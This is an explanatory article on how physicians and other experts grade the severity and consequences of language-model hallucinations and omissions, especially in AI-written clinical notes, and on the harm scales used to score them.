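# Expert review of hallucination severity and consequence in high-risk domains

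## What expert severity review is and why error counts are not enough

Expert severity review is a method for evaluating language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in fields where a wrong statement can injure someone or lose them a court case. Qualified professionals such as physicians, lawyers, and engineers read a model's output, mark what is false or missing, and grade how much harm each error could do. Most of the evidence about the method comes from medicine, where hospitals were grading the harm from human mistakes long before language models existed.

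Expert severity review differs from an ordinary error count because it grades how serious each error is, a step researchers often skip. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 such studies analysed the harm that a model's errors could do to patients. Reported hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, but a hospital cannot tell from any of these rates whether the errors matter.

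### The terms, on one example

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner sees a doctor about back pain. The doctor recommends exercise and warns the patient not to take ibuprofen, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A language model then summarizes the recording of the visit. The summary goes into the medical record, and the patient takes a copy home.

Three summaries of that visit might each contain an error. One reports that the patient's wife has been vomiting, which nobody said. Another supports the exercise advice with a journal paper that does not exist. The third changes "do not take ibuprofen" to "take ibuprofen".

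Each of these summaries contains a *hallucination*, which is content that the source material or the established facts do not support. An *omission* is content that the output should contain but does not. A summary that left out the ibuprofen warning would have an omission but no false sentences.

*Severity* is how bad the result would be if someone acted on the error. Clinicians usually grade it on an ordered scale. For example, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses the World Health Organization's classes, which are none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" covers outcomes that need life-saving or other major treatment, such as a bad stomach bleed from the ibuprofen.

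*Likelihood* is how often to expect the error, or the harm from it, and is separate from severity. The reversed instruction may rarely lead to a bleed, because the patient may remember what the doctor said or a pharmacist may notice the mistake, but a bleed that did occur would be just as severe.

The *operational consequence* is what the error changes in the work that follows: a decision, a procedure, time, money or legal standing. The nonexistent paper barely affects this patient, though it may waste ten minutes of a colleague's time. The same kind of error has much more serious consequences in a court filing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, mention lawyers who faced discipline in 2025 over briefs that contained invented case law.

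A *major error* is one that could change the decision the output is meant to inform if nobody corrects it. The reversed instruction is clearly major. The wife's vomiting is harder to classify because its importance depends on the reason for the visit. It wouldn't affect treatment for back pain, but if the patient had come in with diarrhoea, it would suggest an infection going round the household.

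Something close to this came up in a real study. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had five general practitioners check notes from 57 mock consultations. One note, for a patient with diarrhoea, said that his wife and children were vomiting, when in fact only one child had been. The study's lead clinician still classed the error as non-critical. (A doctor had written that note, not a model.)

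Notes that reverse an instruction or keep a retracted one are not rare either. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace. The AI scribe, a tool that writes up recorded consultations, wrote that the splint had been applied. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that negations made up 30% of the hallucinations in model-written notes.

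It is not always clear what counts as a hallucination. "The doctor discussed ibuprofen for the pain" is literally true of the visit, but most patients would read it as a recommendation. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter argues that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count, even if it is literally true. That seems right for severity review, which is concerned with what readers do as a result.

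### More errors, less danger

Suppose two systems each write 100 visit summaries, and a physician finds these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented symptom in a relative | 18 | 3 |
| Citation of a nonexistent paper | 1 | 1 |
| "Do not take" turned into "take" | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

B makes far fewer errors than A, but four of its errors are reversed instructions that could make a patient bleed, compared with one of A's. Both systems cite the same number of nonexistent papers. A has 15 more invented symptoms and B has three more reversed instructions, so A is safer if one reversed instruction is worse than five invented symptoms. Most doctors would presumably agree that it is, but that is a medical judgement that error counts can't provide.

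Reiter makes the same point more generally, arguing that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them are damaging. A still has drawbacks, because someone has to correct those 15 extra sentences, and a doctor who spends the day deleting minor errors may start to skim.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4 summaries in which errors were common but their average potential harm was low. The *prevalence* of hallucinations (the share of summaries with at least one) was 42%, and that of clinically relevant omissions was 47%. But average harm can be low even when a few errors are severe. System B's average would also look low, since 96 of its 100 summaries contain no reversed instruction.

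An error count can also make a topic look safer than it is if it covers only one kind of error. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports error rates for 2,075 model answers on mental health. Of the 163 answers about crisis and suicidality, 4.3% contained a hallucination, a lower rate than for anxiety, depression or medication questions. But 36.2% left out something they should have contained, the highest omission rate of any topic in the study.

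### What the expert adds

The cheap alternative to physician review is a metric that compares the model's text with a reference text. Suppose the reference sentence is "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine". The dangerous version, "Take ibuprofen with this medicine", keeps five of the seven words and adds none, while a safe paraphrase, "Avoid ibuprofen while on these tablets", shares only one word with the reference. A metric that counts shared words will therefore score the dangerous version higher, even though it could put the patient in hospital.

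Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 automatic metrics against their five clinicians' judgements. Model-based metrics such as BertScore compare learned representations of meaning instead of the words themselves. They did no better than Levenshtein distance, which just counts the character edits needed to turn one text into another.

Norman and colleagues put questions about medicine and politics to GPT-3.5 Turbo and to human experts, then scored all the answers with a set of automatic hallucination metrics. In medicine, the metrics rated the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. The physician had made many factual claims without giving sources, as doctors generally do when talking to patients. This was a small case study with one physician and an old model, so it is little guide to how often such metrics fail. But it does show that they can give better scores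 to answers that look well supported than to answers from someone who knows the subject. Norman and colleagues accordingly propose a definition of hallucination that leaves the judgment to a human expert capable of making it.

Exam-style benchmarks have a different limitation. They test whether a model knows the right answer to a question that has one, and nobody acts on the result. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, note that models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge. They built a benchmark from 100 real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate the benefit or harm of each action a doctor might take. Following the AI's recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. (Doing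 nothing at all would have carried that potential in 37% of cases, so even the worst system beat inaction.)

The expert knows what the next person to read the sentence would do with it. The patient will read "take ibuprofen" and take it, while the next doctor will read about the wife's vomiting and move on. Comparing texts can't reveal these responses because they aren't in the text.

Experts miss some errors, especially rare ones. If a system reverses an instruction once in every hundred summaries, a physician who reads 50 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no reversal. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to reviewing samples of output as part of their case for a fixed benchmark, in which experts grade in advance and the scoring can then run on every new model.

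### Who commissions a review, and for what

Developers commission reviews before release to decide whether a new model or a changed prompt is safe enough to ship. Severity grades also help them set priorities. In the example, the reversed instructions are worth fixing first, even if the fix leads to a few more invented relatives.

Hospitals and firms need severity grades before they buy an AI tool. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *How Health Systems Can Assess the Safety of Clinical AI Tools* (2025), written for such buyers, cites a review in which physicians and pharmacists rated more than 400 answers from one clinical tool. They found the vast majority accurate and a small portion potentially risky, and a buyer would mostly want to read the risky ones.

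Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could earn as much as 30%. Doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* thought the scoring weights were a smaller problem than the agency's reliance on what vendors said about themselves, without independent checks.

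Auditors and watchdogs later review whether an approval was sound and what has to change. Ontario's Auditor General reviewed tests of the approved scribes on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 vendors had some problem with accuracy or completeness: nine invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports incomplete notes or omissions for only 30% of vendors, so the two sources probably count omissions differently. The results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

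These are also error counts, and because every vendor made at least one error, they do little to help a clinic choose between vendors. The clinic would want to know which of the 12 got a drug wrong and whether the mistake could have reached a patient.

England has a similar gap. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these mistakes in practice, and that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device.

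### From hospital records to model answers

Patient safety reviewers have long graded harm. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compares two established procedures, the Harvard Medical Practice Study method and the Global Trigger Tool. In both, nurses screen patient records for warning signs, and physicians then judge whether care harmed the patient, how severe the harm was, and whether it was preventable. This work could require many reviewers. For a Dutch study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported by patients and healthcare professionals*, 55 trained physicians reviewed hospital records in 2005 and 2006, with two physicians reviewing each record.

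Reviewers of software have had to grade harm that might happen rather than harm that already had. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. In one problem, a person who takes a blood thinner has a headache and wants to know what to take for it. Participants said what they would do based on the answers, and an internist and a pharmacist graded the worst plausible outcome from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death). Participants reached a decision in 168 tasks, and in 49 of these the action could have caused harm, including 27 in which it could have killed someone.

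Physicians began rating the potential harm of language-model answers in earnest with Google's Med-PaLM paper, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). Clinicians read answers to 140 consumer health questions without knowing who or what had written them. They separately rated how severe the harm could be if someone acted on the answer and how likely that harm was. The severity options came from a scale that a US health agency had designed for harm during actual care.

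Google's earlier model, Flan-PaLM, had just set a record on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, yet clinicians judged 29.7% of its answers potentially harmful. The figure was 5.9% for Med-PaLM, which Google had adapted with example answers from clinicians, and 5.7% for answers written by clinicians. From Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM, the share of answers with missing content fell from 47.2% to 15.1%, but the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. Counting only incorrect or inappropriate content would therefore have made the safer model look slightly worse. That increase was about four answers in 140 and could easily be due to chance, but the fall in judged harm is far too large to be.

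The Med-PaLM researchers called their severity ratings subjective estimates. They noted that physicians often disagree about severity even when they know exactly what happened to the patient, and that in this case nobody knew who would read the answer or why.

The follow-up, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), had physicians compare pairs of answers, one from a physician and one from Med-PaLM 2. They judged the physician's answer to have the greater extent of possible harm in 41.8% of pairs and Med-PaLM 2's in 6.4%, and rated the rest as ties. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation, still uses ratings of the "extent and likelihood of possible harm", but combines them on a single five-point scale. A remote chance of death and a high likelihood of serious harm can both receive the lowest score, whereas the Med-PaLM ratings kept extent and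 likelihood separate.

Only one clinician rated each Med-PaLM answer, so nobody could check whether a second clinician would have agreed. Researchers now usually report agreement between reviewers in one of two ways. *Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two reviewers gave the same grade. *Kappa* adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

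Raw agreement and kappa can be quite different on the same data. For *OmitEHR* (2026), a tool that searches model-written hospital summaries for omissions, two clinicians judged the same 250 candidate omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Both rejected another 109, so raw agreement was 72%. Kappa is between 0.43 and 0.47, depending on how many of the disputed cases each clinician considered meaningful.

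## How reviewers find, mark and adjudicate errors

The organisers of a review first choose its unit, the piece of text that gets a verdict. It can be a sentence, a claim, a whole response or a recommended action. Reviewers then compare each unit with its source, mark any errors and grade them. Someone settles the cases where they disagree. These choices can change the measured error rate several times over for the same model output.

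### CREOLA, a worked protocol

Asgari and colleagues describe all of these steps for model-written consultation notes. They worked for a company that makes an AI scribe, and they built a web platform, CREOLA, for doctors to check the notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly to test changes to the prompt or the workflow, producing 450 notes. Nearly all the consultations were mock ones from the collection that Moramarco and colleagues used.

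Fifty doctors checked the notes. The team trained the first doctors one to one. As more joined, it switched to a short online course and a questionnaire that they had to answer correctly before they could start.

Two doctors checked each note. For every sentence in the note, the platform highlighted the closest matches in the transcript, and the doctors marked a hallucination if the transcript didn't support the sentence. They then went through the transcript to find clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out, because a reader can't detect omissions from the note alone. This second pass is more tedious, since transcripts averaged 110 sentences and notes only 29.

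The doctors explained each mark in free text and graded each error as major or minor. Where the two doctors differed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided. (Two of the researchers then scored the risk from major errors, using harm and likelihood tables modelled on those for medical devices.)

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
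| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of 191) | 286 (16.7% of 1,712) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of hallucinations are major. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A doctor relying on a note was therefore more likely to miss something important than to read something dangerously false.

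The hallucinations came in four types, which the back-pain visit from the previous section can illustrate:

- *Fabrication* (82 of the 191) is pure invention, such as an examination of the spine that nobody did.
- *Negation* (56) reverses a clinically relevant fact, as when "do not take ibuprofen" loses its "not".
- *Contextual* errors (33) mix up separate topics, for instance by giving the painkiller the dose of the blood thinner.
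- *Causality* errors (20) supply a cause that nobody stated. The patient mentions a warehouse job, and the note blames the job for the pain.

Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what the next person should do. The plan accounted for 21%, the assessment for 10.5% and symptoms for 5.2%. These appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, which would mean that about 40 of the 84 major ones were in the plan. By contrast, only 10% of major omissions concerned the explanation and plan, while 55% concerned the current complaint and 35% the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

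The 1.47% rate pools several experiments, so it doesn't describe any single system. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing, and the resulting 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians, and another started with deliberately bad notes to test whether a second pass by the model would repair them.

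The best prompts did much better than the average. One left 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and another left 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues say this beats human note-taking, for which Moramarco and colleagues had found 1 error and 4 omissions per note, but those figures include minor errors. With minor omissions included, the first prompt left 84 in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is not far below 4. Asgari's team also refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to test them, so new consultations would probably produce more errors.

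All the model-written notes came from one early version of GPT-4. The vendor, TORTUS, describes GPT-4 as a case study for a method that works with any model, and the method is certainly less dated than the numbers. The senior clinicians who settled disagreements were on TORTUS's team, which is a more awkward limitation. Asgari and colleagues don't report how often the two doctors agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the result depends on the vendor's judgement.

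### What each unit hides

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds tiny, but a note has about 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. (The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad notes.)

The two CREOLA rates also have different denominators. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate (3.45%) is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate (1.47%). The omission rate looks small because its denominator covers the whole transcript, including a lot of greetings and small talk that no note should include.

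Reviewers can instead flag whole responses. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* defines its hallucination rate as the share of cases in which the response had at least one hallucinated item. This rate is easy to understand, and clinicians can use it to judge how often to expect a response with a hallucination. But it counts a response with one error the same as a response with ten. In *One note in three*, 177 of 565 notes had at least one verified error, and one of those notes had 18.

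Counting errors instead of flagged notes requires someone to decide when two marks refer to the same error. The same audit searched each note 12 times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and produced 618 verified findings. One way of merging repeats reduces these to about 265 distinct errors, while another leaves between 352 and 529.

Reviewers can also assess units smaller than a sentence. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of rehabilitation reports, split the text into 1,459 phrases and discarded 269 that were only titles. Of the remaining 1,190, reviewers classed 9.0% as hallucinations and another 19.7% as "deductions", a category between supported text and hallucination. A stricter review without this middle category might count both as hallucinations, for a rate of 28.7%.

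In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 clinicians the same 33 predetermined questions about the content of each of 30 summaries, such as whether the admission date was correct. A clinician who answered "no" had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated, and to point to the faulty passage in the summary or the source. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication section had the most hallucinations.

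A fixed list ensures that every reviewer judges the same things, including the medicines, but it doesn't cover errors its designers didn't think of. Deschepper and colleagues added an open question for such errors, which seems a sensible precaution for any review of this kind.

When a model gives advice, the natural unit for reviewers to judge is the recommended action, as in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. This keeps the review close to what happens to the patient, but it ignores false statements that don't change the action. If a model cited a nonexistent journal paper to support a sound recommendation to exercise, reviewers would not count the citation as an error.

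When experts mark errors at the level of the phrase or sentence, researchers can still calculate the share of notes with an error, or with a major one. Recording only a flag per note loses the details, and recovering them later means paying the experts to read everything again.

### What counts as an error

Even with the unit settled, reviewers need to know how bad a passage has to be before they mark it. *One note in three* measured the effect of this threshold. Its reviewers were AI models, so the same model could judge the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, with only the instruction changed. The strict instruction was to reject a suspected error whenever there was a defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the record, even if minor.

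The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The gap between the best and worst scribes, in the share of suspected errors confirmed, was about 4.5-fold under the strict instruction and 1.2-fold under the lenient one, and two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking. If a buyer compares error rates from two different reviews, the difference could easily come from the instructions rather than the products.

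Human reviewers may be nearer the lenient end. The researchers showed two clinicians 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rejected despite rating them important, mixed with confirmed errors and unlabelled. The clinicians judged all 13 genuine. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. Including some items known not to be errors would help show which explanation is right.

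Searching for errors unaided is a different task from checking possible errors that have already been flagged. *One note in three* cites a scribe vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have raised some false alarms, and the clinicians may have missed some errors.

The written instructions should include a rule on whether a reasonable inference counts as an error, because reviewers will otherwise make up their own. If a patient describes a week of burning pain after meals and the note records "reflux", some reviewers will accept it as a reasonable reading and others will mark it as a diagnosis that nobody gave. *One note in three* cites another vendor's study in which relabelling clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate from 35.2% to 9.1%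 on the same notes.

The other rule concerns facts in the wrong place. The researchers examined 40 suspected omissions that their panel had rejected and found that 10 were facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether it is good enough for a fact to appear elsewhere depends on the reader. For example, a pharmacist who checks only the medication list will miss an allergy recorded under social history.

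### Grading and adjudication

Once reviewers have marked an error, they grade it. CREOLA's doctors had one question to answer, whether the error could change diagnosis or management. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to *One note in three*, sets out a longer procedure whose questions come in a fixed order:

1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
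2. Does it remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, for example by dropping an allergy? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Anything else is peripheral.

"Take ibuprofen" is graded critical at the first question. A missing penicillin allergy might pass the first question, since nobody is prescribing penicillin that day, but fail the second. A grader torn between two grades chooses the lower one, to prevent grade inflation. This rule suits researchers who want to be sure that the errors they report as critical really are critical. A hospital screening a tool for danger might well prefer the higher grade.

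Two reviewers will still disagree on some items, and the rule for resolving disagreements can matter as much as the grading. In *One note in three*, two AI reviewers from different companies each judged 5,898 suspected errors and disagreed on 812. A third model decided those cases, upholding 195 and rejecting 617, which produced the total of 618. Counting only the errors that both reviewers upheld would have given 423, while counting every error that either reviewer upheld would have given 1,235.

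Some studies average the reviewers' scores instead. This works reasonably well for overall quality, but it can hide a warning about harm. Suppose three physicians grade a record on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). One notices a tenfold overdose and gives a 7, while the other two miss it and give 0. The average is 2.3, which on some scales means little more than extra treatment. A senior reviewer who saw all three grades and a free-text reason for the 7, like those in CREOLA, would presumably check the dose.

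No adjudication rule can rescue an error that every reviewer missed, since there is no disagreement to settle.

### Blinding

Reviewers who know that a model wrote a note may search it harder for invented details, or judge it more leniently if they like the product. Most careful comparisons therefore hide the source, which takes more than removing a label because model-written text has a recognisable style. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital judged 292 pairs of summaries. The model's summaries were more concise and less complete, so a reviewer might have learned to spot them after a few dozen pairs. Asking reviewers at the end to guess the source of each text would show whether the blinding had worked.

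Blinding is impossible when physicians review drafts of their own visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of an AI scribe, physicians evaluated ten drafts on each of two days and recorded whether each contained accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations or biased language. They knew that AI had written the drafts, and nobody else checked their answers. However, because they had been in the room, they would know things that a transcript doesn't show, such as that a patient had winced when standing up.

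### Human-written notes as a baseline

People also leave things out and write down things that didn't happen, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate from the same reviewers. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. *One note in three* cites a vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Some of the hallucinations counted in the physicians' notes may be things the physicians saw but didn't say aloud.

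A baseline can also show how hard the task was. HealthDay reports on a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers worked from recordings of the same five primary care cases. Six blinded raters scored each note, according to NEJM Clinician. The human notes were better in all five cases, and Epocrates gives the largest gap as 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, for a back-pain visit recorded with background noise. Without the human notes, one might have blamed the noise for the low AI score. The people heard the same noise and coped with it. (The scale measures the quality of a note and not the harm its errors could do.)

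*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compared the model's omissions with physicians' own notes. An audit of 50 model-written drafts found six omissions, and the researchers checked what six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were unimportant rather than critical to safety. They may be right, but the comparison shows only that physicians commonly leave these items out, and busy emergency physicians could all be skipping something that matters.

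The audit also found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed it, but the least experienced physician left it in.

Reviewers can trust one set of summaries less than another even when the two sets get the same quality score. In the Dutch study, the model's and the physicians' summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

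### Physicians and models on the same poisoning cases

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed both physicians' and models' records for harm, using 256 cases of acute poisoning from a Chinese emergency department. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each used a patient's earlier notes to write the record of the first ward round by a senior physician, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan. Three senior emergency physicians then graded the models' records and the real one without knowing which was which.

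| | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score (out of 25) | 23.86 | 23.30 | 24.14 |
| Errors per record | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| Omissions per record | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average potential harm (0 to 7) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 2 | 5 | 8 |

DeepSeek had the best quality score but also the most errors, the highest average harm and the most high-harm records. It earned quality points for listing alternative diagnoses thoroughly and for discussing the patient's prognosis, which the physicians tended to keep short. A hospital choosing by quality score alone would have picked the system with the worst harm figures.

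The physicians fabricated information about as often as the models. One record listed blood pressure drugs as given to a patient who had not received them. Others contained mix-ups between milligrams and grams, or careless copying errors that changed fluid around the lungs to fluid around the heart. GPT-5.1 ordered a lower level of nursing care than a critically ill patient needed, and DeepSeek overrated the severity of several poisonings, which could lead to overtreatment.

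Zhu and colleagues report that average harm did not differ significantly between the three groups (P = 0.38) but that the number of high-harm records did (P = 0.02). P is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were alike. Recalculating from their published figures gives the opposite result. For average harm, the averages and their spread give P below 0.001, so the models' records were probably somewhat more harmful overall. The groups had 2, 5 and 8 high-harm records out of 256 each, which gives P of about 0.16, weak evidence of a difference.

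The study's graders checked every record against the earlier notes, so it is unclear how they could tell a fabrication from something the physician had newly discovered on the ward round. Zhu and colleagues report how well the graders agreed on quality but not on harm, and they don't say whether the graders could guess which records came from a model. If the true rates of high-harm records for physicians and DeepSeek are close to the observed rates, a study would need roughly 560 records from each, about twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

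## How severity scales are defined and turned into scores

The scales reviewers use to grade errors come from hospital incident reporting, medication safety, machine translation and work on language models. They differ mainly in the question the reviewer answers, so the same sentence can get quite different grades on two scales.

| Scale | Levels | Question the reviewer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor | 2 | Could the error change diagnosis or management? |
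| World Health Organization (WHO) harm classes | 5, from none to death | How badly was the patient harmed, and how much treatment did it take? |
| NCC MERP index, for medication errors | 9, from A to I | Did the error reach the patient, and what happened then? |
| MQM, for translations | Usually 3 or 4 | How much does the error reduce the usability of the text? |
| NOHARM, for medical advice | 9 | Do the benefits of this action outweigh its harms, and by how much? |

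### Two levels

CREOLA and Moramarco and colleagues both use two-level scales. CREOLA's levels are major and minor, and Moramarco and colleagues' are critical and non-critical. A doctor can usually choose between two levels in seconds, and the choice is directly relevant to care.

The drawback is that an error that sends a patient for a needless blood test gets the same "major" grade as one that doubles the dose of a blood thinner, because both change management. To separate such errors, the CREOLA team had to grade the major ones again on a second scale for harm.

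Other industries have their own versions of this scale. Reiter mentions a tourism study that graded errors by business impact (low, medium or high), which presumably means damage to the company rather than to the traveller.

### The WHO harm classes

The WHO developed its patient safety classification in 2009 for harm that had already happened to patients. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, give the full definitions. In short:

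- *None*: the patient had no symptoms and needed no treatment.
- *Mild*: symptoms were mild or any loss of function was short, and the patient needed at most minor treatment or extra observation.
- *Moderate*: the patient needed more than that (another operation, say), stayed longer in hospital, or had lasting harm.
- *Severe*: the patient needed life-saving or other major treatment, lost life expectancy, or had major lasting harm.
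- *Death*: the incident probably caused the death or brought it forward.

Each class mixes how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and what treatment it takes. As a result, a near-fatal allergic reaction that resolves the same day can get the same grade as a lifelong disability. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), who defined the key terms in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, thought it desirable in principle to record these things separately, but noted that they overlap a lot.

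Class names aren't standard either, so two studies that both report "severe harm" may be counting different things. NHS England (2019) counts any permanent or long-term harm as severe, while the WHO counts such harm as moderate unless it is major. Permanent loss of feeling in one fingertip would therefore be severe under NHS England's definition and moderate under the WHO's.

Cooper and colleagues compared 21 harm scales used in primary care, including the WHO's. Of the scales designed specifically for primary care, four treated a hospital admission as severe harm and two treated it as moderate. In Cooper's team's own version of the scale, the rating depends on the admission, so a few hours of observation in an emergency department is moderate harm and several weeks in a high-dependency unit is severe.

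Only six of the 21 scales took account of psychological harm, and the WHO's did not. This is a gap for chatbots. Suppose a model misreads a scan report and tells someone they have cancer, and they spend three weeks in dread before a doctor corrects it. They have no physical symptoms and need no treatment, so the WHO class is "none". Cooper and colleagues would call the harm moderate, their grade for longer-lasting anxiety that doesn't need formal treatment.

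### Nine categories for medication errors

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has an index with finer steps. The council saw the need for a standard index in 1996 and last revised its index in 2022. The middle column below paraphrases the categories from NCC MERP (2022), and the right-hand column applies them to the visit summary with the instruction for a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen.

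| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | The AI scribe tends to drop the word "not" |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | The doctor corrects the draft |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | The patient takes a tablet and is fine |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | The doctor orders a blood test, which is normal |
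| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | A small bleed, treated at the clinic |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay | A stomach bleed and three nights on a ward |
| G | Permanent harm | A bleed in the brain that leaves one arm weak |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | The patient's heart stops and staff restart it |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | The patient dies |

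The same wrong sentence can be rated anywhere from B to I, depending on who reads the draft and how much harm the patient happens to suffer. This works for a hospital recording what happened, but someone reviewing a model before release usually has no patient or outcome to rate and has to imagine them.

The instructions therefore have to specify which outcome reviewers should imagine, and this choice may well matter more than the choice of scale. If reviewers grade the worst possible outcome, nearly every mistake about a blood thinner is an I. If they grade the most likely one, the ibuprofen sentence is probably a C, since most people who take a tablet or two won't bleed. Bickmore and colleagues' reviewers graded the worst *plausible* outcome, which is a reasonable compromise but leaves each reviewer to decide what counts as plausible.

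NHS England bases the degree of harm only on the actual impact on the patient. Any grade from a risk matrix, which also takes likelihood into account, goes in a separate field.

The index has two features that suit model output. Category B covers errors that a clinician caught in the draft, which would score zero on a scale of patient harm. The index also specifies that an error of omission reaches the patient, so reviewers cannot put a missing allergy warning in Category B on the grounds that the patient never saw it.

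Reviewers may not be able to tell nine categories apart. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), which asked hospital users to sort 27 scenarios, notes that some categories could seem very similar. Categories E and F, for instance, differ only in whether the patient needed a hospital stay, and that may depend on how cautious the doctor was.

### From grades to one number: MQM

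A hospital with 400 graded errors from two scribes will probably want a single score for each scribe. Translation researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters mark each error in a translation, name its type and grade its severity. As *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes, a formula then computes the translation's score, rather than the raters assigning one. Anyone who disagrees with the formula's weights can change them without paying the raters again.

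In W3C's *MQM Terminology*, severity means the effect of an error on the usability of the text. Each error has a penalty that depends on its severity, and the basic score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{total penalty}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

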